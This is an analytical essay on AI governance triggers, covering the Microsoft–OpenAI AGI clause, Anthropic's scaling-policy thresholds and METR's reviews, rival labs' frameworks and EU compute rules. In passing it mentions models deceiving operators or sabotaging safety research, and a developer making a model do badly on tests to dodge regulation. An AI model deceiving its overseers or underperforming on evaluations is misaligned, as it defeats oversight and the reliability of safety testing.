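Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Several of Microsoft's rights no longer depended on whether AGI had been reached. Six months later, the companies changed the terms again.

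| Microsoft's right | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Use of OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
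| Exclusive hosting of the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models | Until AGI | Ended |

A lot of money still depended on the panel's decision. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was more than $20 billion, so at the reported rate of 20%, its payments to Microsoft came to over $4 billion a year. OpenAI would have wanted the panel to say yes, while Microsoft would mostly have wanted it to say no.

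Microsoft did have one reason to welcome AGI. The earlier contract had barred it from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The new terms allowed this but limited training compute until AGI was "declared", whereas the revenue share lasted until the panel "verifies" AGI. If the contract used the same words as the announcement, a declaration that the panel rejected might have lifted the compute limits without ending the payments.

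The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI. This design was reasonable because OpenAI had the most to gain from a declaration and was unlikely to withhold one. The panel's job was to stop a false declaration from taking effect.

Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed very little about how the expert panel would work. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that they hadn't said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. They also didn't say how sure the panel had to be, how long it could take or whether it would give reasons. The contract may have covered all of this. If it didn't, the companies were taking a large risk, since courts seldom overturn an expert's decision.

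Altman and Nadella couldn't have helped the panel much, because they had no shared definition. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist also set a goal to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" when the time came.

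The restructuring gave OpenAI ordinary shares, which removed the cap on its investors' returns. If the contract still defined AGI by the most that early investors could earn, it referred to a limit that no longer existed. On 27 February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). But they had never published the definition, so readers couldn't tell whether it still involved profits.

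### Dates replace the trigger

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement that removed the condition. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would stop sharing its revenue with OpenAI, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a research firm that follows the company, both concluded that the clause was no longer in effect. OpenAI didn't publicly declare AGI during the six months that the panel was part of the deal.

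A date is a criterion that both sides can predict and neither can manipulate, and it will still work in 2032. But it doesn't measure what AI can do. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft can use it through 2032, which the 2019 clause was meant to prevent. OpenAI had said its duty was to humanity, but only the two companies were parties to the contract, so they could drop the protection without asking anyone else.

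The cap on payments has a little of the old clause's effect. An AI system that could do most jobs would probably bring in enormous revenue, so OpenAI would reach the cap and stop paying sooner. The companies haven't published the amount of the cap.

### Why the clause ended

The history of the clause suggests that neither a number nor a panel could be trusted to decide a question with such high stakes. The companies changed the method twice, and each change made it harder for OpenAI to end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI. In October 2025 they set a fixed end date for Microsoft's access to models and products, probably its most valuable right, even though they were also appointing a panel. OpenAI also said the final agreement would provide "long-term clarity" and greater predictability.

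Nobody ever used either method. The panel had no declaration to check, and OpenAI never came close to $100 billion in profits. The committees that rule on credit default swaps decide questions with a lot of money at stake, though they work from detailed definitions and published rules.

Commercial needs explain the timing better. According to Directions on Microsoft, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI planned to use Amazon's chips, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the deal. OpenAI needed the money and the freedom to sell through other clouds. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring, so it would profit from OpenAI's growth on any cloud. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft was also becoming less dependent on OpenAI and had its own frontier models by June.

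These needs don't explain why the AGI condition had to go, because the companies could have opened up the cloud business and still let the panel end the payments. An invented example shows what OpenAI gave up. Suppose it owed Microsoft $4 billion a year for the five years through 2030, a total of $20 billion, unless the panel verified AGI first. If OpenAI saw a 40% chance of that each year, it would expect to pay about $5.5 billion. If Microsoft saw a 5% chance, it would expect to receive about $17.2 billion. Guaranteeing the payments would cost OpenAI $14.5 billion by its own estimate, but gain Microsoft only $2.8 billion by Microsoft's.

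OpenAI would have agreed to that only if it got something valuable in return or no longer expected the panel to confirm AGI any time soon. It did get a cap on its payments and access to other clouds, and these commercial gains are enough to explain the deal. But a company confident that it was about to build AGI, and that a panel would agree, would have demanded a great deal for giving up the clause. Most likely, commercial needs led the companies to renegotiate, and an undefined trigger was one of the easier things to trade away.

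## How to set triggers in a company safety policy

OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to remove the AGI condition from their contract, but a company can usually remove a condition from its own safety policy with only its board's approval. The company also decides whether the condition has been met. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest public record of triggers that a company controls in this way, because Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and has logged each revision since.

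The first version of Anthropic's safety policy centred on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against theft and misuse. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023 and ASL-3 to the next level of danger. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

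### Tests every three months and a sixfold margin

The 2023 policy also set a numerical schedule and safety margin for testing. Anthropic had to repeat its tests for dangerous abilities every three months, and the tests were supposed to give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so twice the computation with a method twice as efficient gives four times the effective compute.

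In October 2024 Anthropic listed the places where it had broken the letter of these rules, and changed the rules at the same time.

| Requirement | What Anthropic did | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the tests within three months | Finished three days late | Six months |
| Test autonomy on specified placeholder tasks | Used newer tasks without amending the policy, which the old wording may have required | Clearer wording |
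| Draw out a model's full ability | Left basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step | A general duty to match the effort a real attacker would make |
| Keep a sixfold margin | Ran tests in one area that weren't designed to show it | A general duty to estimate how abilities will grow |

The three-day delay is the easiest breach to prove and the least important. Anthropic used the time to improve the tests, and a company that rushed them to meet the deadline would have complied with the policy and learned less. The third breach could have done more harm, because a model that isn't allowed to reason step by step may look safer than it is.

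A more basic fault of the sixfold margin was that nobody knew how to calculate from tests of an existing model what a model with six times the effective compute could do. Anthropic admitted that it couldn't confidently make such predictions with its methods. Although the margin was stated as a number, nobody could check mechanically whether a model was within it.

One of the original triggers also proved too sensitive. The 2023 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, Anthropic decided that this level of ability didn't justify those safeguards and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that only prompts further tests.

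The most important change in 2024 was to the burden of proof. Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was well short of each threshold, instead of relying on fixed tests. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025 allowed it to release a model with ASL-2 safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If they were not, or if this was in doubt, the model needed ASL-3 safeguards.

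### Safeguards without a verdict

That rule took effect in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping with biological weapons, though it hadn't decided that the model had done so. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones.

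Anthropic handled a threshold for automated research similarly. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but conceded that this judgment required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing it would have required the company to explain the main dangers of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, so it wrote one for Opus 4.6 anyway.

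In both cases the company applied a safeguard without deciding whether its trigger had been met. This is a good way to handle an ambiguous threshold if the safeguard imposes little burden, and Anthropic reported that ASL-3 had come at a reasonable cost. The choice would be much harder if the safeguard were a halt to training.

A company can also weaken a safeguard as its trigger approaches. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic amended the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect that danger. The argument is reasonable, but it is less convincing because Anthropic made the change so close to the release.

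A correct decision to apply a safeguard also doesn't guarantee that the safeguard works. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's second general report about the dangers of its models, notes that Anthropic had disclosed a gap in its classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months.

By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that pre-set levels of ability were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act, but a company has a weak case for asking others to act against a danger when it is unsure whether that danger has arrived.

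### The end of the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, dropped the original promise to pause. It separated what the company would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the most demanding safeguards into the second group. Anthropic gave the example of protecting a model from the most capable spy agencies. The research organisation RAND had called this level of security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require government help. Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but it said this would undermine the policy's spirit.

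Two commitments to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

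Neither commitment applies if a rival is close behind and its safeguards are poor or unknown. That is probably the usual situation, since companies know little about one another's unreleased models. Anthropic itself expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which scenario it is in. It may still pause voluntarily, but uncertainty usually means that these commitments don't require a delay, whereas under the 2024 rule it led to more safeguards.

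The critical essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts that the company's reasoning was sound and that nobody lied. It argues that this is the worrying part, because the industry's safest commitment still "did not survive once it became a disadvantage". Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in the month of the change, and investors valued it at $965 billion by the end of May.

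*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the policy by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company was always able to revise it. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The author concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding [itself] to the mast".

The defence is right about the text, since Anthropic changed the policy openly, through the procedure it had laid down, and before it reached the levels whose requirements would have been hardest to satisfy. But this also means that the promise to pause was never tested in a case where keeping it would have required a large sacrifice. Outsiders who had relied on the promise to limit the company's behaviour had only a statement of what the company intended at the time.

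### From an entry-level researcher to a doubled pace

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research more than any other.

| Version | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two separate levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute |
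| February 2026 | Among other things, AI that can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| April 2026 | The same idea, with a note that it refers to progress in AI's abilities rather than researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | AI that could replace the company's whole research staff, or a doubled pace of progress that Anthropic can "observe or expect" |

Under the July version, the pace of progress must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

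The July revision also specified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools only kept progress steady after every other source of progress had stopped contributing, a case the earlier wording had left open. Progress would then be much faster than it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to detect AI improving itself at an increasing rate. That is a good reason, but the change made the trigger harder to meet, and it took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the company's next assessment. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

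In the policy's example of a doubled pace of progress, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computation and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace fits two such years of progress into one, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 that year, not 18. At f times the normal pace, it grows by a factor of 9ᶠ a year.

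| Pace compared with normal (f) | Growth in effective compute in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9× |
| 1.3 | 17× |
| 1.5 | 27× |
| 1.97 | 76× |
| 2 | 81× |
| 3 | 729× |

In this example, doubling the pace also takes much more than doubling productivity. If computation still grows 3 times a year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient for the total to reach 81, which is three normal years of improvement in one. In a standard economic model where labour and the computers used for experiments matter equally, tripling the output of ideas with the same computers takes 3², or nine, times as much labour.

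Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this kind of model to estimate that AI must speed up researchers by a factor of 4 to 9 to double overall progress. She raises this to about 10 for late 2026, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls that October, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at a factor of about 12.

The February wording could also be read as a doubling of researchers' productivity, and by that reading the threshold had probably been met by the summer. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. All his models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. But by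 the reading that Anthropic chose in April, it was still in dispute in November whether the threshold had been met.

### A dispute over 1.97

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in mid-August, covered the company's models as of 15 July. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of 2. An unredacted version, which METR read, was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

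METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed it.

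Anthropic's public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a year's worth of progress takes about 185 days at 1.97 times the normal pace and about 183 days at double the pace, and no existing measure of AI progress can detect a difference of two or three days. The policy has no near-miss band, such as a range from 1.5 to 2.5 in which any estimate requires an outside check. With that band, the company would have had little reason to care which side of 2 its estimate fell on.

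METR also published a broader study of the company, with access to staff, internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence was an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Brinsa, METR thought that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The estimate also depends on which models are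 included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that it had been about 1.7 before the newest unreleased models were added.

Even a precise figure of 1.9 or 2.1 wouldn't have settled the matter, because METR's baseline differs from the policy's. METR compared the recent pace with the preceding 19 months, which may have included a slow stretch. The policy requires comparing it with the fastest extended period before AI contributed much. If progress in that period had been 20% faster than in METR's baseline, an estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

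Cotra, who also works at METR but took no part in the study and wrote in a personal capacity, concluded from the published version that the threshold "has already been crossed". Like other outside readers, she could not examine much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. His reason for the redactions is hard to dismiss, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research would increase the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. But the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's account instead of the company's.

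### Met by expectation

Anthropic declared the threshold met in an unusual place, the risk disclosures it had to make to investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its first filing, on 26 October, warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed in current models.

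Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the filings and found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. One day before the last filing, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The assessment is compatible with the filing because it concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

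Measurement had settled rather little of this.

| Part of the threshold | What measurement showed | What people had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The pace has doubled | A benchmark index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before | Which models to count and how to weight hard tasks |
| The comparison is with progress without AI | The pace in earlier years | How fast progress would have been in 2026 without AI's help |
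| Automation plausibly explains much of it | Faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause | AI's share of the increase, which METR put at roughly 80% in October |
| The trend is likely to accelerate further | Nothing directly | Forecasts for future models |

The argument for letting expectations count is strong, because benchmark scores show the results of research done months earlier. A company that waits for scores to prove a doubling will act after the faster research has already produced its next models. A doubled pace would also make the older timetables too slow. At ninefold growth a year, the sixfold margin of 2023 would have lasted almost ten months (ln 6 / ln 9 = 0.82 years). At 81-fold growth a year, it would have lasted less than five months, which is shorter than the six-month testing interval Anthropic adopted in 2024.

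However, outsiders can't check an expectation. As Zinner points out, the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and forecasts for future models were among the material METR couldn't publish. A company could use the same freedom to put off a declaration by saying it expects a slowdown. Requiring a dated forecast with each determination would be a modest improvement. The reviewer would keep the forecast confidential, and it would be published two years later.

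An early declaration does little harm here, because the consequences are moderate and don't require Anthropic to slow down. The company plans to do ambitious security research, keep detailed records of its AI development and have other AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour, improve its internal attempts to defeat its own safeguards, and report publicly on all of this at regular intervals.

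The one strict procedural consequence, an outside review, may not apply yet. The review becomes compulsory when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. The November determination was about the company's future pace and didn't name any model. Read literally, the threshold has been met even though no model has crossed it. The drafters surely didn't intend that gap, and Anthropic could close it by treating every model released after the determination as highly capable.

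### The incentive to find that nothing has happened

A company is more tempted to read doubtful evidence as a "no" when a "yes" would do it more harm, and with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, it can defend either answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's business plan as depending on AI that improves AI, and reports the company's claim that it would lose to its rivals without it. A threshold that halted such research would threaten the whole plan.

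The 2024 rule left less room for that temptation, because a company that privately thought it had plausibly exceeded a factor of 2 could hardly have shown that it was well below that factor.

If a missed trigger is four times as harmful as a false one, the company should declare the threshold crossed whenever the probability p that it has been crossed is above 20%, since that is when 4p > 1 − p. A group of experts who think a crossing is plausible but lean against it may well put p between 20% and 50%. Under these assumptions, Anthropic should have declared the threshold met in August.

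The November declaration suggests that the incentive isn't always decisive, although the circumstances were special. Companies that mislead investors about a serious risk can face lawsuits, so Anthropic had a legal reason to err on the side of disclosure. It doesn't have that reason when it writes a voluntary report. Investors may also have welcomed the news that its research was speeding up. And since the policy no longer contained a promise to pause, the declaration constrained Anthropic much less than it would have under the 2023 version.

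Outside review is the main remedy Anthropic has tried. METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in the February 2026 risk report and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also asked for more leading indicators of progress, and by August Anthropic was reporting some.

The terms of these reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could veto its publication or redact anything in it, but did neither. For the November studies, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR was free to disclose any redactions and whether the missing material affected the findings. These terms are better because readers can judge how much the redactions matter.

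Speed remains a problem. METR published its review 113 days after the date that the August report covered. At double the normal pace, that delay equals seven and a half months of ordinary progress, and the company had stronger models by then. Under the policy, reviewers should comment within 30 days of receiving a report, which would help, but the report's description of the models may already be up to 30 days old when it is published.

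The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, gained some powers over the company's risk reports in April 2026. It can demand an outside review of any report, even if the company might prefer to avoid one. The trust must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. If the company justifies a risky decision mainly by arguing that other developers' models are just as dangerous, both the trust and the board must approve the report.

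The trust cannot declare a threshold met. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether an ordinary risk assessment is adequate. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. Employees are also a check of sorts, since at least 200 must receive each report without redactions and employees can report suspected breaches anonymously.

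### A fixed wait of 14 days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a mechanically resolved commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. The existence of a new model triggers the wait, and anyone can calculate when it ends, so nobody has to determine how dangerous the model is or how fast the field is moving.

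The 14-day wait also becomes more demanding as progress speeds up. It takes up about 15% of the time between frontier models if a new one arrives every three months, and nearly half if one arrives every month.

Somebody still has to judge when an updated model counts as a new one and when to start counting time. METR's study used the date a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, and the same date would work here if the rule also barred the few researchers who get access earlier. Outsiders can't see that date for an unreleased model, so they would need a reviewer to confirm it.

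The wait's weakness is that it doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is. A harmless model is delayed as long as an alarming one, and after 14 days the company may proceed whatever it has found. A company could reasonably use both the wait and the research threshold, since the wait guarantees some time for testing and the threshold is meant to determine what should be done about the results.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind word theirs

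Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards before release if a model reaches High capability, and during development if it reaches Critical capability. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". All three companies have a trigger for AI that speeds up AI research.

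| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 (Critical) | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Double the earlier pace, observed or expected | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | Substantially faster than historical rates, as a result of using the model |
| Replacing researchers | The whole research staff, at up to five times the cost | A superhuman AI research scientist | Any Google team that works on improving AI algorithms, at a similar cost |
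| Who decides | The company | The company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The company |

A doubled pace would meet Anthropic's criterion but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold one. However, OpenAI attached a heavier consequence, committing to halt further development of a Critical model until it had worked out adequate safeguards. OpenAI also has a lower research threshold, at the High level, for a model as useful as giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's wording has no number, so nobody can dispute whether a 1.97-fold increase counts as doubling, but outsiders have almost nothing to check.

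OpenAI labels the arrival of a superhuman researcher a leading indicator and the fivefold pace a lagging one. Requiring that pace to be sustained for several months prevents one lucky model from setting off a false trigger. But it also means the lagging indicator can't be met until AI has been developing at five times its former speed for months, which is a long time to wait in the situation the framework is meant to prevent. Google DeepMind's trigger for the pace of progress also depends on progress that has already happened.

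Google DeepMind partly makes up for this by setting alert thresholds below the critical levels. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. The company concluded that the model hadn't reached the critical level, but that a successor might within months, and began preparing its response. Declaring an alert requires little of the company, so it is less tempted to explain the alert away. Anthropic's policy suggests adding earlier, easily measured thresholds for automated research too, but doesn't set any.

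### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, meaning it might help people carry out serious cyberattacks. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke OpenAI's safety framework. According to Fortune, the group argued that a model at that level needed safeguards against its own misbehavior, such as deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. The allegation was more serious than it would once have been, because a California law now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

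OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring those extra safeguards only if a model combined High ability in cybersecurity with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the text wasn't ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading makes sense as an explanation of the term's purpose, because a model that can't pursue a plan for long is less able to sabotage anything, however good it is at finding security flaws. But OpenAI asked readers to accept a second condition that the critics couldn't find in the text, at a time when that condition excused a release. Courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, and here OpenAI had drafted the term, interpreted it and applied it to its own product.

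The second condition was also hard to verify. OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and the opinion of its internal experts. The dispute over the sentence's meaning therefore ended in a judgment that outsiders couldn't repeat. OpenAI could have avoided most of the trouble by amending the sentence before the release. Readers could then at least have objected to the new condition before a product depended on it.

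## How to set thresholds in law

OpenAI wrote, interpreted and applied the framework that critics accused it of breaking. A law can give those jobs to different bodies, but its drafters still have to specify which developers it covers, often before the relevant models exist. The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to do this.

### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but it can't run a benchmark until the model exists. By then it has paid for the training and may already be using the model internally. A developer that wants to avoid regulation can also make its model do badly on a test. Hiding a large training run is harder, because the run leaves records of chip purchases, electricity use and cloud bills. A developer that cuts its compute to stay below a threshold will usually get a weaker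 model.

Cost also rises with compute. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at 40% of its top speed. If it rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million. A compute threshold therefore exempts universities and most start-ups without the law having to name them.

The usual estimate for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

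Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Compared with the EU's 10²⁵ |
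|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Almost four times as much |

These figures roughly match two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models from 2024. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also let developers estimate training compute by multiplying together the number of chips, the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for the larger model. At 40% of top speed, that gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about 16% more than the first method.

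The guidelines accept an error of up to 30%, which matters only near the threshold. A developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵, and so fall outside the law. An error of that size could not put the 405-billion-parameter model below the threshold.

The formula can also be badly wrong for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting all its parameters gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the EU threshold. The correct figure is 3.3 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold, because idle parameters perform no operations and shouldn't be counted. The guidelines therefore offer the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

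Somebody also has to decide which operations count. Under the guidelines, a developer includes the computation it used to generate private training data, even for examples it later discarded. If it merges two models, it must add up the training compute of both, so it can't avoid the threshold by training a model in halves. It can leave out the computation used for safety tests, for failed experiments, and for training a larger model whose answers it uses to teach a smaller one (distillation).

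### The EU's presumption, step by step

The EU's AI Act treats 10²⁵ FLOP as evidence of something harder to measure, not as dangerous in itself, and lets both the developer and the Commission argue that the number is misleading.

1. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which means abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.
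3. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. This can happen before training begins.
4. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception.
5. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users.
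6. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure.

The second and fourth steps form a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that follows from a measurement unless the affected party disproves it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the most about the model. The guidelines require arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so raising a reasonable doubt probably isn't enough. A developer also can't rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards, since even a good filter doesn't remove a dangerous ability from the model.

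A developer also gains nothing by prolonging the argument, because it must test the model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft while the Commission considers its case. If it wins, those duties end on the day it hears the decision, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

Many developers' best argument will be that their models are no longer among the most advanced. Under the guidelines, high-impact capabilities don't refer to a fixed level. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the EU threshold. A developer whose new model used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could reasonably argue that it is well behind the leading models, and the Commission will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold.

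False triggers are easier to correct under this system than missed triggers. A developer above the threshold has the test results and a strong reason to use them. If a model is below the threshold, the Commission has to notice it and build the case itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The panel of 60 independent experts that can alert the Commission had only recently held its first meeting by the end of July.

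### What the EU has done so far

The obligations have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions no designation and no successful rebuttal. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, though it can withhold trade secrets.

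On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The presumption can therefore have much of its effect without a published ruling, because a developer that accepts it notifies the Commission and complies.

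The EU's Digital Markets Act is a similar law with a longer record. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper", with special duties towards its users and competitors, if its size and user numbers pass fixed thresholds. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were exceptions. In April 2024 it designated Apple's iPadOS even though it fell short of the thresholds. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, argued that its high market value came mainly from its business in China, but an EU court rejected the argument in July 2024.

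So EU officials use their discretion in both directions. But online platforms were easier to judge, because a platform's influence over businesses is visible in the market. The Commission may have to judge an AI model's abilities before training has finished, based on the developer's own forecasts.

### The American order and the laws that followed

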